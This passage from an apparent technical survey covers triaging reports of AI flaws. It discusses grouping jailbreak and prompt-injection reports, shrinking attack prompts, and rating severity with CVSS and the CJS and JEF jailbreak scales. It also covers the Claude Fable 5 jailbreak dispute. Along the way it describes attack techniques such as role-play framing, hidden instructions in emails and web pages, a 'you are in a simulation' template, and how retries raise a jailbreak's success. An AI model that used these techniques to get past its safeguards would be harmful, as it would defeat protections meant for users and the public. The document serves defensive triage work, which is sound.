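A language model leaves no useful stack trace because it runs essentially the same functions whether it refuses or complies. The traces for R1, R2 and R3 would look alike, so a triager has to compare something else, such as the prompts or how different models respond to them. Suppose, as before, that R4's reporter pasted R1's prompt unchanged. For jailbreak reports, a good method should group R1, R2 and R4, which share the role-play framing, and leave out R3, the homework request. R4 should also carry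 a note that it concerns another company's model.

A hash of the whole prompt finds only exact copies. It groups R1 with R4, once someone has transcribed R1's screenshot, but misses R2, which is in Portuguese. Adding the model to the hash would also separate R4 from R1. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) discarded an attack as a duplicate only if an identical one had targeted the same model and the same scenario. The attacks came from a public contest in which participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent would read, and 8,648 successful attacks remained after duplicates were removed.

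A normalised hash ignores differences in formatting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, measured how much this helps on 8,414 malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an AI agent. They kept three levels of reuse apart:

| Level of reuse | Rule for counting two skills as one | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Same hash | 7,562 |
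| Copies with different formatting | Same hash after tidying line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines | 7,539 |
| Shared templates | Similarity score of at least 0.68, directly or through other skills | 4,588 |

Tidying the text removed only 23 more copies. The procedure left capital letters and punctuation unchanged, but even a more aggressive one could not have matched reworded text.

The similarity score finds partial copies. Its largest component compares the sets of three-word sequences in two texts, $A$ and $B$:

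$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose two jailbreak prompts have the same 200-word framing but end in different ten-word requests. They share 198 sequences out of 218, so $J = 0.91$. If the framing were only 20 words, they would share 18 out of 38, and $J$ would fall to 0.47.

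Comparing every pair of prompts in full is slow in a large collection. MinHash speeds this up by applying a random hash function to every three-word sequence in a prompt and keeping only the smallest result. Two prompts have the same smallest result with probability $J$. With 100 different hash functions, the share of matching results estimates $J$ to within about ten percentage points, and each prompt requires storing only 100 numbers.

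Wang and colleagues combined Jaccard similarity with four other measures, including TF-IDF. Before comparing two skills, they replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, so that copies of a template with different targets would still match. This revealed overlap between two sources that had no identical skills in common. Shared templates covered 42% of one and 63% of the other.

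A language model checked the groups by judging 72 pairs of skills, each pair from the same group, without seeing their scores. It found a shared template in every pair. The check included no pairs from different groups, so it could not reveal missed matches. Wang and colleagues also flagged 15 groups in which some members may be connected only through other members, including the largest group, with 146 skills. They use the groups to avoid putting related skills in both the training and the test data, and they do not claim that a shared template means the same attack.

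On the example reports, matching word sequences would again group R1 with R4 and miss R2. It could also wrongly merge R1 with R3 if both reporters had pasted the same long document into their requests.

### Embeddings and density clusters

An embedding model trained on several languages may place R2 close to R1. The shared topic could still make the embeddings of R1 and R3 more similar, as it could with embeddings of the reporters' descriptions. Research on large collections of attacks shows that this problem is serious.

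Early work used public material. Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts from online communities in *Do Anything Now* (2023), and *WildTeaming* (2024) extracted tactics from chat logs. Contests have since produced collections of attacks, and the organisers know which ones worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) embedded the successful attacks from a contest with 1.8 million attempts. It linked two attacks if they had different goals and a cosine similarity above 0.9, and treated each connected set as a group.

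Dziemian and colleagues used the same method with a threshold of 0.8 and found five groups of attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation, and these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. However, in each of the first four groups they list, all the attacks came from a single participant. The groups therefore show how widely one template works, but not how many people found the weakness independently.

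The number of groups also depends heavily on the algorithm. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected 208,095 different prompts from a contest to trick an email assistant into sending a message. They clustered the prompts by their TF-IDF word weights, using two algorithms. K-means, which puts every item in one of a fixed number of groups, made 500 groups. HDBSCAN made 198 and left 92,615 prompts (45%) ungrouped as noise.

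Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, tested whether such groups correspond to techniques. They took 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks, removed the attacker's request from each and labelled the techniques that remained. They clustered embeddings of the templates without using the labels. With k-means, the groups' agreement with the labels was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.51 when they instructed the embedding model to represent how a prompt was built instead of what its writer requested. HDBSCAN made between 2 and 16 groups, depending on the embedding model, and in one case left 81% of the templates as noise.

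Even with the better embeddings, the grouping depended heavily on who wrote the template. Two templates with the same techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones, compared with 15% for random pairs. A second reporter's report that uses a different role-play could end up far from R1, while one prolific reporter's unrelated jailbreaks could end up together. The effect may be weaker in a real queue, because benchmarks contain many templates built from a few sentences.

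Abdelnabi and colleagues found a practical way to set a similarity threshold. They wanted to block paraphrases of first-phase attacks in the second phase of their contest, so they used a program to paraphrase the known attacks and set a separate threshold for each sentence based on the results. A triager could do the same for each master report and include translations among the paraphrases, which would give the tool a better chance of matching R2 with R1.

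### Technique labels

Removing the request before the comparison, as Damianakis and Psounis did, stops R1 from matching R3 merely because both concern category X. This works if the framing and the request are separate, as in R1. Without its request, R3 consists of little more than the words "for my homework", which could match almost anything. If the framing is a story and the request is part of its plot, it may not be possible to separate the two cleanly.

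A language model can instead read the whole prompt and name the technique. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attacks with a scheme of 34 techniques in six classes and quote the words that justified each label. One of the two researchers labelled 300 of the attacks without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the researcher and the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Nobody else labelled the sample, so it is unclear whether people who had not designed the scheme would agree as closely.

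This scheme separates R3 from the rest, because a role given to the model counts as "scenario framing" and a real-world purpose such as homework counts as "social engineering". R2 might get an extra label for its change of language, in which case its labels would not match R1's exactly. Exact matching is too strict, since the 4,663 benchmark templates had 631 different combinations of labels. But sharing one label may mean very little, because 99% of the templates had a label from the class "instruction manipulation". The triager could give rare labels more weight, as TF-IDF does with rare words.

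Broad categories cause a similar problem. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts conversations from a contest into seven jailbreak families, and 696 of the conversations (51%) involved impersonation or fiction. A label that broad would group R1 with half the reports in the queue.

Other projects use a model to propose the categories. Dziemian and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They embedded the descriptions and grouped them into nearly 1,000 clusters, then used a stronger model and their own judgement to reduce these to 27 strategies. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to derive 12 families from successful attacks. They separately checked 200 model-written labels and found 198 correct, but those labels distinguished only three broad strategies. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) instead sorts 279,675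 prompts from an online game using an existing list of techniques. It uses active learning, in which people label the examples that will be most useful for training a classifier.

These lists differ in length because people made them for different purposes. For triage, the categories should be narrow enough that reports with the same label often have the same fix, but none of these projects tested whether theirs are.

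### Which models fail, and what happens inside them

Two prompts may exploit the same weakness if they work on the same models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on whichever of 15 models could handle the scenario, which gave each attack a pattern of successes and failures. But this pattern may depend more on the attack's strength than on its kind. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Two unrelated but powerful techniques could therefore produce the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses.

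Chance can also distort the results. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on a model on which the attacks had worked before. R3's prompt produces the forbidden advice so rarely that it could seem not to work in a short test. R1 and R4 use the same prompt, so their patterns would differ only by chance. R2's pattern might differ only because some models are better at Portuguese than others.

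A more informative test changes one part of the prompt at a time. The triager can translate R1's framing into Portuguese, add R2's request and compare the new prompt's failure rate with that of R2's original prompt. If the two rates are similar, and much higher than the rate for R2's request alone, the two reports probably share a technique.

A developer can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. According to *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), Ball and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreak strategies differ in how they change a model's activations relative to the same request without a jailbreak. Subtracting the request's effect might stop R1 from matching R3 just because both involve category X. R1's developer could not use this method on R4, because R4 concerns another company's model. The developer cannot see that model's activations,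 and even if it could, it could not compare them directly with those of its own model.

### Shrinking a prompt to its essential part

Long prompts are hard to compare because most of their text may have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), removes the irrelevant parts automatically. It cuts a failing input into pieces and keeps any smaller version that still fails. If no smaller version fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

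Suppose a prompt has eight sentences and only the third and fourth are needed to cause the failure. The program tests sentences 1–4, which still cause the failure, so it discards the rest. It then tests 1–2, which don't cause it, and 3–4, which do. Neither 3 nor 4 causes it alone, so the program stops after five tests. If the two necessary sentences were 3 and 6, neither half of the prompt would cause the failure, and the program would have to remove smaller pieces one at a time. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the prompt's length.

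For a model, "still fails" has to mean that the failure rate stays above some threshold, which should be higher than the failure rate of the bare request. Some participants in the contest behind *Guarding the Guardrails* succeeded by asking directly, so a program that accepted any failure could cut away all the framing around the request.

Suppose R2's full prompt fails 30% of the time and its request alone fails 5% of the time. The program could run each shortened prompt 25 times and accept it if at least four runs fail. It would then accept 97% of cuts that leave the failure rate at 30% and 3% of those that reduce it to 5%. A cut that reduces the rate to 15% would have about an even chance of being accepted, so several such cuts could gradually lower the rate. The triager should therefore rerun the final version many times and compare its failure rate with the original's.

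The five tests in the example would now take up to 125 runs instead of five. The program can do fewer by accepting a cut as soon as the fourth failure appears, which takes about 13 runs on average at a 30% failure rate. Rare failures need many more runs. If R3's full prompt fails 5% of the time and the bare request 1%, each test needs about 190 runs for similar reliability.

A shortened prompt may also fail for a different reason from the original, just as a shortened software input can trigger a different bug. Shrinking does not guarantee better groups either. Igor looks for the shortest path to each crash before comparing crashes, yet it grouped different bugs together more often than GPTrace did. Shrinking is most useful for a few important reports with long prompts, where the triager can read the shortened prompt and try its remaining framing with other requests.

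### Ranking by diversity

When clustering leaves half the reports as noise, a triager may do better without groups. Chen, Groce and colleagues proposed an alternative for compiler crashes in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013). Their tool sorts the crashes so that those from different bugs appear early in the list. After each item, it picks the one that is least like everything already listed. If $S$ is the set of reports already on the list and $d$ is the distance between two reports, the next report is the one with the largest value of

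$$\min_{s \in S} d(x,s)$$

Suppose R1 is listed first. Its distance is 0 from R4, 0.3 from R2 and 0.6 from R3, and R2 and R3 are 0.5 apart. R3 comes second because it is furthest from R1. R2 comes third because the nearest report already listed, R1, is 0.3 away, and R4 comes last because it is an exact copy of R1. The triager sees both techniques in the first two reports without having to choose a threshold or a number of groups.

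The order depends on the quality of the distances. If the embeddings mainly reflect topic, the first reports will cover many topics and perhaps only one technique. Spam and garbled text also tend to rank high because they resemble nothing else, so the triager should filter them out first. The list also doesn't show how many reports describe each problem, so the triager wouldn't see a sudden increase in copies of R1. This ordering suits a large batch that arrives all at once, such as the attacks from a contest, better than a daily queue in which each new report needs a master report.

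## Rating and predicting severity

After sorting the reports into distinct problems, the triager decides how serious each one is. A problem's severity often differs from its priority, which is how soon someone should work on it. A misspelt company name on a start page harms nobody, but someone will probably fix it the same morning. A crash that destroys data may wait if it affects only a version that almost nobody still runs.

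For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by a vulnerability's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity scale from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random. The score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to attack. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced the rule with a broader decision framework. Another tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. AI developers have no equivalent for model flaws, but they could search their logs for copies of a reported prompt to help estimate how likely people are to exploit it.

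### Predicting severity from a report's text

Menzies and Marcus published an early severity predictor, SEVERIS, in *Automated Severity Assessment of Software Defect Reports* (2008). They trained it on NASA's defect reports. It kept the most informative words in each report and derived if-then rules that linked those words to one of NASA's severity levels.

Lamkanfi and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting the Severity of a Reported Bug*, simplified the task to two classes, severe and non-severe. They left out reports marked "normal", because that is the default and many reporters never change it. Their classifier, naive Bayes, multiplies the evidence from individual words as if the words occurred independently:

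$$\frac{P(\text{severe} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{not severe} \mid \text{words})} = \frac{P(\text{severe})}{P(\text{not severe})} \times \prod_{w} \frac{P(w \mid \text{severe})}{P(w \mid \text{not severe})}$$

If severe and non-severe reports are equally common, and "crash" appears ten times as often in severe reports as in non-severe ones while "menu" appears half as often, a report with both words has odds of 10 × 0.5 = 5 to 1 of being severe. With about 500 training reports per class, precision and recall were between 0.65 and 0.75 for Mozilla and Eclipse, and somewhat higher for the desktop project GNOME. The task was easier than a triager's because it left out reports rated "normal", which are often the hardest to classify.

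These tools learn from labels that people assigned, and the labels are inconsistent. *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2016) compared the labels on duplicate reports, in which different people had rated the same problem. Around 51% of the duplicate reports from OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse had inconsistent labels. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, because a bug that merely annoyed one reporter could have lost another a day's work. Either way, no program can match two conflicting labels for the same problem, so none can reach 100% accuracy.

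Later researchers replaced word counts with neural networks and language models, and often predicted CVSS scores from the short descriptions in the CVE catalogue. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) surveys this research and reports a test of six families of language models on more than 31,000 CVE entries, in which GPT-5 got about 79% of the individual CVSS ratings right on average. A score depends on eight such ratings, so if the errors were independent, all eight would be right only about 15% of the time.

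### How CVSS turns ratings into a score

In version 3 of CVSS, an assessor rates a vulnerability on eight metrics, each with a formal definition. Take a website that lets any logged-in user change an account's email address without entering the password again:

| Metric | What it records | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success needs special conditions | Low | 0.77 |
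| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs first | Low | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a victim must do something | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the attack crosses into another security authority | Unchanged | selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much data the attacker can read | Low | 0.22 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can change | Low | 0.22 |
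| Availability (A) | How much service the attacker can disrupt | None | 0 |

When the scope is unchanged, the formula is

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Here impact is 2.51 and exploitability is 2.84, so the score is 5.4. A score of 0 is rated None, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical.

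The same ratings always give the same score, but choosing them requires judgement. If an assessor reasons that a new email address allows a password reset, and therefore an account takeover, they would rate confidentiality and integrity High (0.56), which raises the score to 8.1. If they also decide that the scope has changed, a steeper formula applies and the score becomes 9.6 (Critical).

Version 4 has no such formula. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them. They used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe, then spread the available scores over the ranking.

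CVSS barely accounts for flaws that occur only sometimes. In version 3, an attack that needs repeated attempts, such as one that must win a race between two threads, can count as high complexity. That changes one weight from 0.77 to 0.44 and would lower the 8.1 score to 6.8. The reduction is the same whether the attack works one time in three or one in 10,000.

### Why language models rate reports too high

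Feng and colleagues' own experiment used full bug bounty reports, which are more like flaw reports than short CVE descriptions are. They took 240 reports in which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on every CVSS rating, all from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine learning software. The reports describe vulnerabilities in software, not misbehaviour by models. Eight language models scored each report using up to four prompt styles, with or without a worked example and step-by-step instructions.

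| Method | Reports given the right level |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Medium" | 39.17% |
| Word weights (TF-IDF) with a conventional predictor | 42.92% |
| DeepSeek-R1, best prompt | 45.42% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, best prompts | 49.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on other reports | 56.25% |

With 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about six percentage points. The 56.25% is also optimistic, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings based on results from the same 240 reports.

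Most errors overstated severity. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports correctly. Between 5% and 42% of predictions were wrong by two levels or more. This pattern fills the top of a triager's queue with minor problems, whereas random errors would leave the order roughly right.

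Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports and traced the errors to three confusions.

**Possible harm and demonstrated harm.** One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned that this might let them install a program for remote access. The agreed rating for confidentiality impact was None because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the confidentiality impact High.

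In CVSS, a flaw's scope changes only if its harm crosses from one security authority to another, however large the harm is. The specification gives the example of a Microsoft Word flaw that exposes all of a computer's system files. The scope is unchanged because Word and those files are under the same security authority. All eight models classified the scope as changed, and GPT-4o's explanation was that the damage crossed from the application into the operating system.

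When a report left out a detail, models often noted the gap and then raised the score. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, and reports seldom contain the evidence needed to rule out every such route and justify a low one. This explanation fits the finding that accuracy was lowest for types of vulnerability whose severity depends on unstated context, such as what a server does with an uploaded file.

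The four reports are a small basis for a general theory, and nobody has counted the confusions across the whole benchmark. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. Feng and colleagues respond that accuracy did not increase with capability among the models they tested, but those models cover a narrow and outdated range.

They did try Claude Opus 5.5, with a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, on three of those four reports and one new one. It made no arithmetic errors, whereas two of the older models had given 9.8 for ratings that work out at 10.0. It also classified the Word example correctly, although it may have remembered the example. The new report described an email change without a password check. Opus 5.5 inferred an account takeover that the reporter did not claim, and scored the flaw 6.1. After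 another model put the reporter's claims and the observed effects in separate fields, the score fell to 4.2. The US National Vulnerability Database gives this flaw 3.5, while Huntr gives it 8.1 because its label includes the takeover. The two published labels disagreed on three of the four reports, so some of the ratings that the benchmark counts as errors are probably defensible.

Jailbreak reports are even more likely than ordinary bug reports to cause the first confusion. R1's screenshot shows advice in category X, and a reader can easily imagine someone acting on it and succeeding. R1 can also cause the third confusion because it omits how often the framing works, and a model that defaults to the worst case would treat one success as a reliable attack. A looser version of the scope confusion can also arise when one alarming answer makes a technique look universal, even though how bad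 an answer is doesn't show how many kinds of request the technique unlocks.

Separate fields for what the reporter observed, what the reporter claims and what nobody has established would help with all three, but raters would still have to decide how far to follow the chain of consequences. In one of the four cases, a weaker model given the reorganised report scored only the file that the demonstration had created, and so rated the flaw too low. For a jailbreak, it is more useful to rate what the user can now do that they could not do before than to rate the screenshot alone or an imagined catastrophe.

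### The severity of a flaw that occurs only sometimes

For flaws that ordinary users meet by accident, severity can start from expected harm. If $N$ is the number of relevant requests per day, $p$ the failure rate and $h$ the harm per failure, then

$$\text{expected harm per day} = N \times p \times h$$

The earlier example of a wrong dose for a common medicine shows why the failure rate alone is a poor guide. Compare it with an assistant that invents a citation half the time when someone asks for court decisions from one small jurisdiction:

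| | Wrong dose | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Relevant requests per day | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Failures per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm per failure, in points | 100 | 1 |
| Expected harm per day | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The rare flaw scores ten times as severe, even though it causes fewer failures. The points are a judgement, and the ranking would reverse if a wrong dose were less than ten times as harmful as an invented citation. A triager can measure the failure rate with repeated runs, and the developer can estimate exposure from its logs, but no test measures $h$. Recording the three numbers separately lets colleagues see which one they disagree about.

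Attackers can retry a prompt that fails, so for jailbreaks, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, should replace $p$, and the number of likely attackers should replace $N$. Suppose one jailbreak works 50% of the time and another works 5% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the first is almost certain to succeed at least once, and the second has a 99.4% chance. A jailbreak that works once in 10,000 attempts would still have only a 1% chance over the same 100 attempts.

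Current models fall in the range where retries matter. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests safeguards with jailbreak attacks, put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra, rising to 95% and 51% in fifty attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Some attacks probably work often and others never, so an attacker gains more by changing the technique than by repeating one that has failed.

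Another option is to measure the attacker's cost directly. If each attempt costs $c$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost also reflects defences that a failure rate misses. For example, if a developer closes accounts after a series of blocked requests, that limits $k$, and the attacker has to pay for new accounts as well as attempts.

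Harm doesn't always grow with the number of successful attacks. An attacker who wants one set of instructions needs only one good answer and can share it with others. In that case, the harm depends on whether anyone succeeds and on how much the answer adds to what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

### Two severity scales for jailbreaks

In summer 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

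| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | the output speeds up even experts | existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | the technique works on many tasks and targets | it works on a single vulnerability (0 points) |
| Ease of weaponisation | it works on the first or second try | it needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | the technique is already public | it took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

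Two rules override the sum. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the computed level is a minimum, which assessors may not lower but may raise, for example if no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another open finding. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials explain is CJS-0.

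Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve, even if nobody fixes it, so a triager should record the date of each rating and which other tools the assessor compared the model with.

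This comparison with other tools makes sense for a single skilled attacker. It is less convincing when a jailbreak gives thousands of novices something that experts already have, since Anthropic's test of capability gain is whether the output helps experts "and not only novices". It also makes one developer's rating depend on its competitors, because the same jailbreak would be rated less severe if a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

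The bug bounty programme 0DIN takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* publishes its whole formula:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

$BV$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and $BM$ is the share of tested models it affects. 0DIN caps the counts at 6 vendors and 15 models. $RT$, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works. $FD$, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatic tests measure fidelity by checking for the content a complete answer would include. The tests cover subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. To qualify for a bounty, an answer must score at least 70% or 80%, depending on the subject. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the result as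 a standard basis for triage and disclosure.

The role-play framing in R1, R2 and R4 can serve as an example. Say it works on 2 of 6 vendors, 3 of 15 models and 2 of 5 subjects, with an average fidelity of 60%. Then

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25 \times 0.33 + 0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6) = 4.1$$

The same framing would score 7.0 if it worked on every vendor and model, with no change in subjects or fidelity. A flawless jailbreak that unlocked every subject, but only on one model from one vendor, would score 6.5. JEF therefore ranks a mediocre jailbreak that works everywhere above one that completely defeats a single company's most capable model. That ranking may suit a bounty programme that serves many vendors, but it doesn't suit that company. JEF also has no term for harm, so verbatim text from a novel and instructions for a weapon contribute equally to retargetability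 and fidelity.

Neither scale includes a measured failure rate. CJS accounts for unreliability under ease of weaponisation, where many retries lower the score, and partly under capability gain, which falls if an expert has to pick the few useful outputs from many bad ones. But ease of weaponisation is supposed to measure human effort, and a short program can resend a prompt 59 times unattended. Retries should lower the score only if they take skill, cost a lot or get the attacker caught. Assessors may also raise the level for one sufficiently dangerous output, even if the technique that produced it was unreliable.

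JEF counts a model as either affected or not, and its published definition doesn't state how many attempts a tester can make to decide this. The failure rate could still affect the score through fidelity, but two testers could treat refusals differently and both follow the formula correctly. If the framing above fails to produce an answer 70% of the time and the tester counts each refusal as zero, the average fidelity falls from 60% to 18% and the score from 4.1 to 2.9. If the tester averages only the successful answers, the score stays at 4.1.

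More scales are in development. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, has drafted a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system in November 2026 that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These scales would not help with R5 or R6, which involve no jailbreak. They also rate the technique apart from the product, but Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems.

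### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic drafted its scale after a disagreement about severity led it to take one of its models offline. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable cybersecurity model with strong safeguards for general use. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, and the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so on 12 June it suspended both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everyone.

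The government said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak of a model with dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said at first that it had received only verbal evidence. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution.

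Outside critics of the shutdown went further, arguing that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that nobody can remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison also feared that officials without technical knowledge would ban any model that could help people secure their code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the government's report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her for it, also discussed the case publicly.

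Anthropic's evidence indicates that the capability gain in the reported examples was close to zero, which would make the finding CJS-0. That evidence is strong for those vulnerabilities but weaker for the technique as a whole, because the technique might still work on harder bugs than the ones other models can also find. A low rating, like those of the Low reports in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, is a claim that there is nothing worse. To support it, a tester would have to apply the technique to vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its most capable models, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards found them extraordinarily strong, but it gives no results for such a test.

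Anthropic wrote its scale after the dispute and gave a decisive role to the axis on which it had based its defence. That doesn't make the axis wrong, and CNAS had proposed a similar one before Anthropic published any, under which already available capabilities also count as low severity. The other three CNAS axes are how many domains the jailbreak covers, whether it works in long agentic tasks as well as short chats, and how many people can reproduce it.

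Anthropic considered the flaw minor in severity but still gave it high priority, training a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Another jailbreak, published by a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, received more attention at the time. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, attributes the shutdown to it, whereas both Anthropic and CNAS point to the Amazon report. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic did not consider Pliny's method a true jailbreak, because it did not get past the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. Here the two sides disagreed about whether the finding was valid at all, which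 depends on whether the policy covers what the model writes or what the whole system lets through.

Hall also reports how many jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue still worked on successive models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because the shutdown interrupted the test, so the fall from 130 to 91, between two completed tests, is better evidence of progress. But the counts don't measure severity. Eleven jailbreaks that produce mild rudeness would matter less than one that reliably unlocks help with attacks on a power grid, and Hall doesn't give the severity of the eleven.

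### Developers as judges of their own flaws

In the Fable 5 dispute, most of the public evidence about severity came from the company whose product was under suspicion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this a general problem. They say developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, so one company might consider a finding minor that another rates as most severe. Developers also benefit from low grades because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Fear of lawsuits gives them another reason to grade low, since a written record of a severe flaw could later help to prove negligence. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and reports that even these developers listen but dispute severity and set their own deadlines for fixes.

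In the developers' defence, an outsider can estimate a failure rate by sending prompts, but only the developer can see how many users send similar requests, which safeguard failed and whether anyone is already using the technique. Reporters are not neutral either, because bounties usually increase with severity. The email flaw was rated 8.1 on Huntr but 3.5 in the national database, which shows how far a negotiated rating can rise.

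Anthropic's draft, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave support, partly answers the objection. It makes the criteria public and forbids companies to lower a computed level. However, that rule only applies after someone has scored the axes. A developer that wants a low grade can score capability gain as zero, which ends the calculation. That score depends on which other tools the developer chose for comparison, so a zero needs a second opinion more than any other score.

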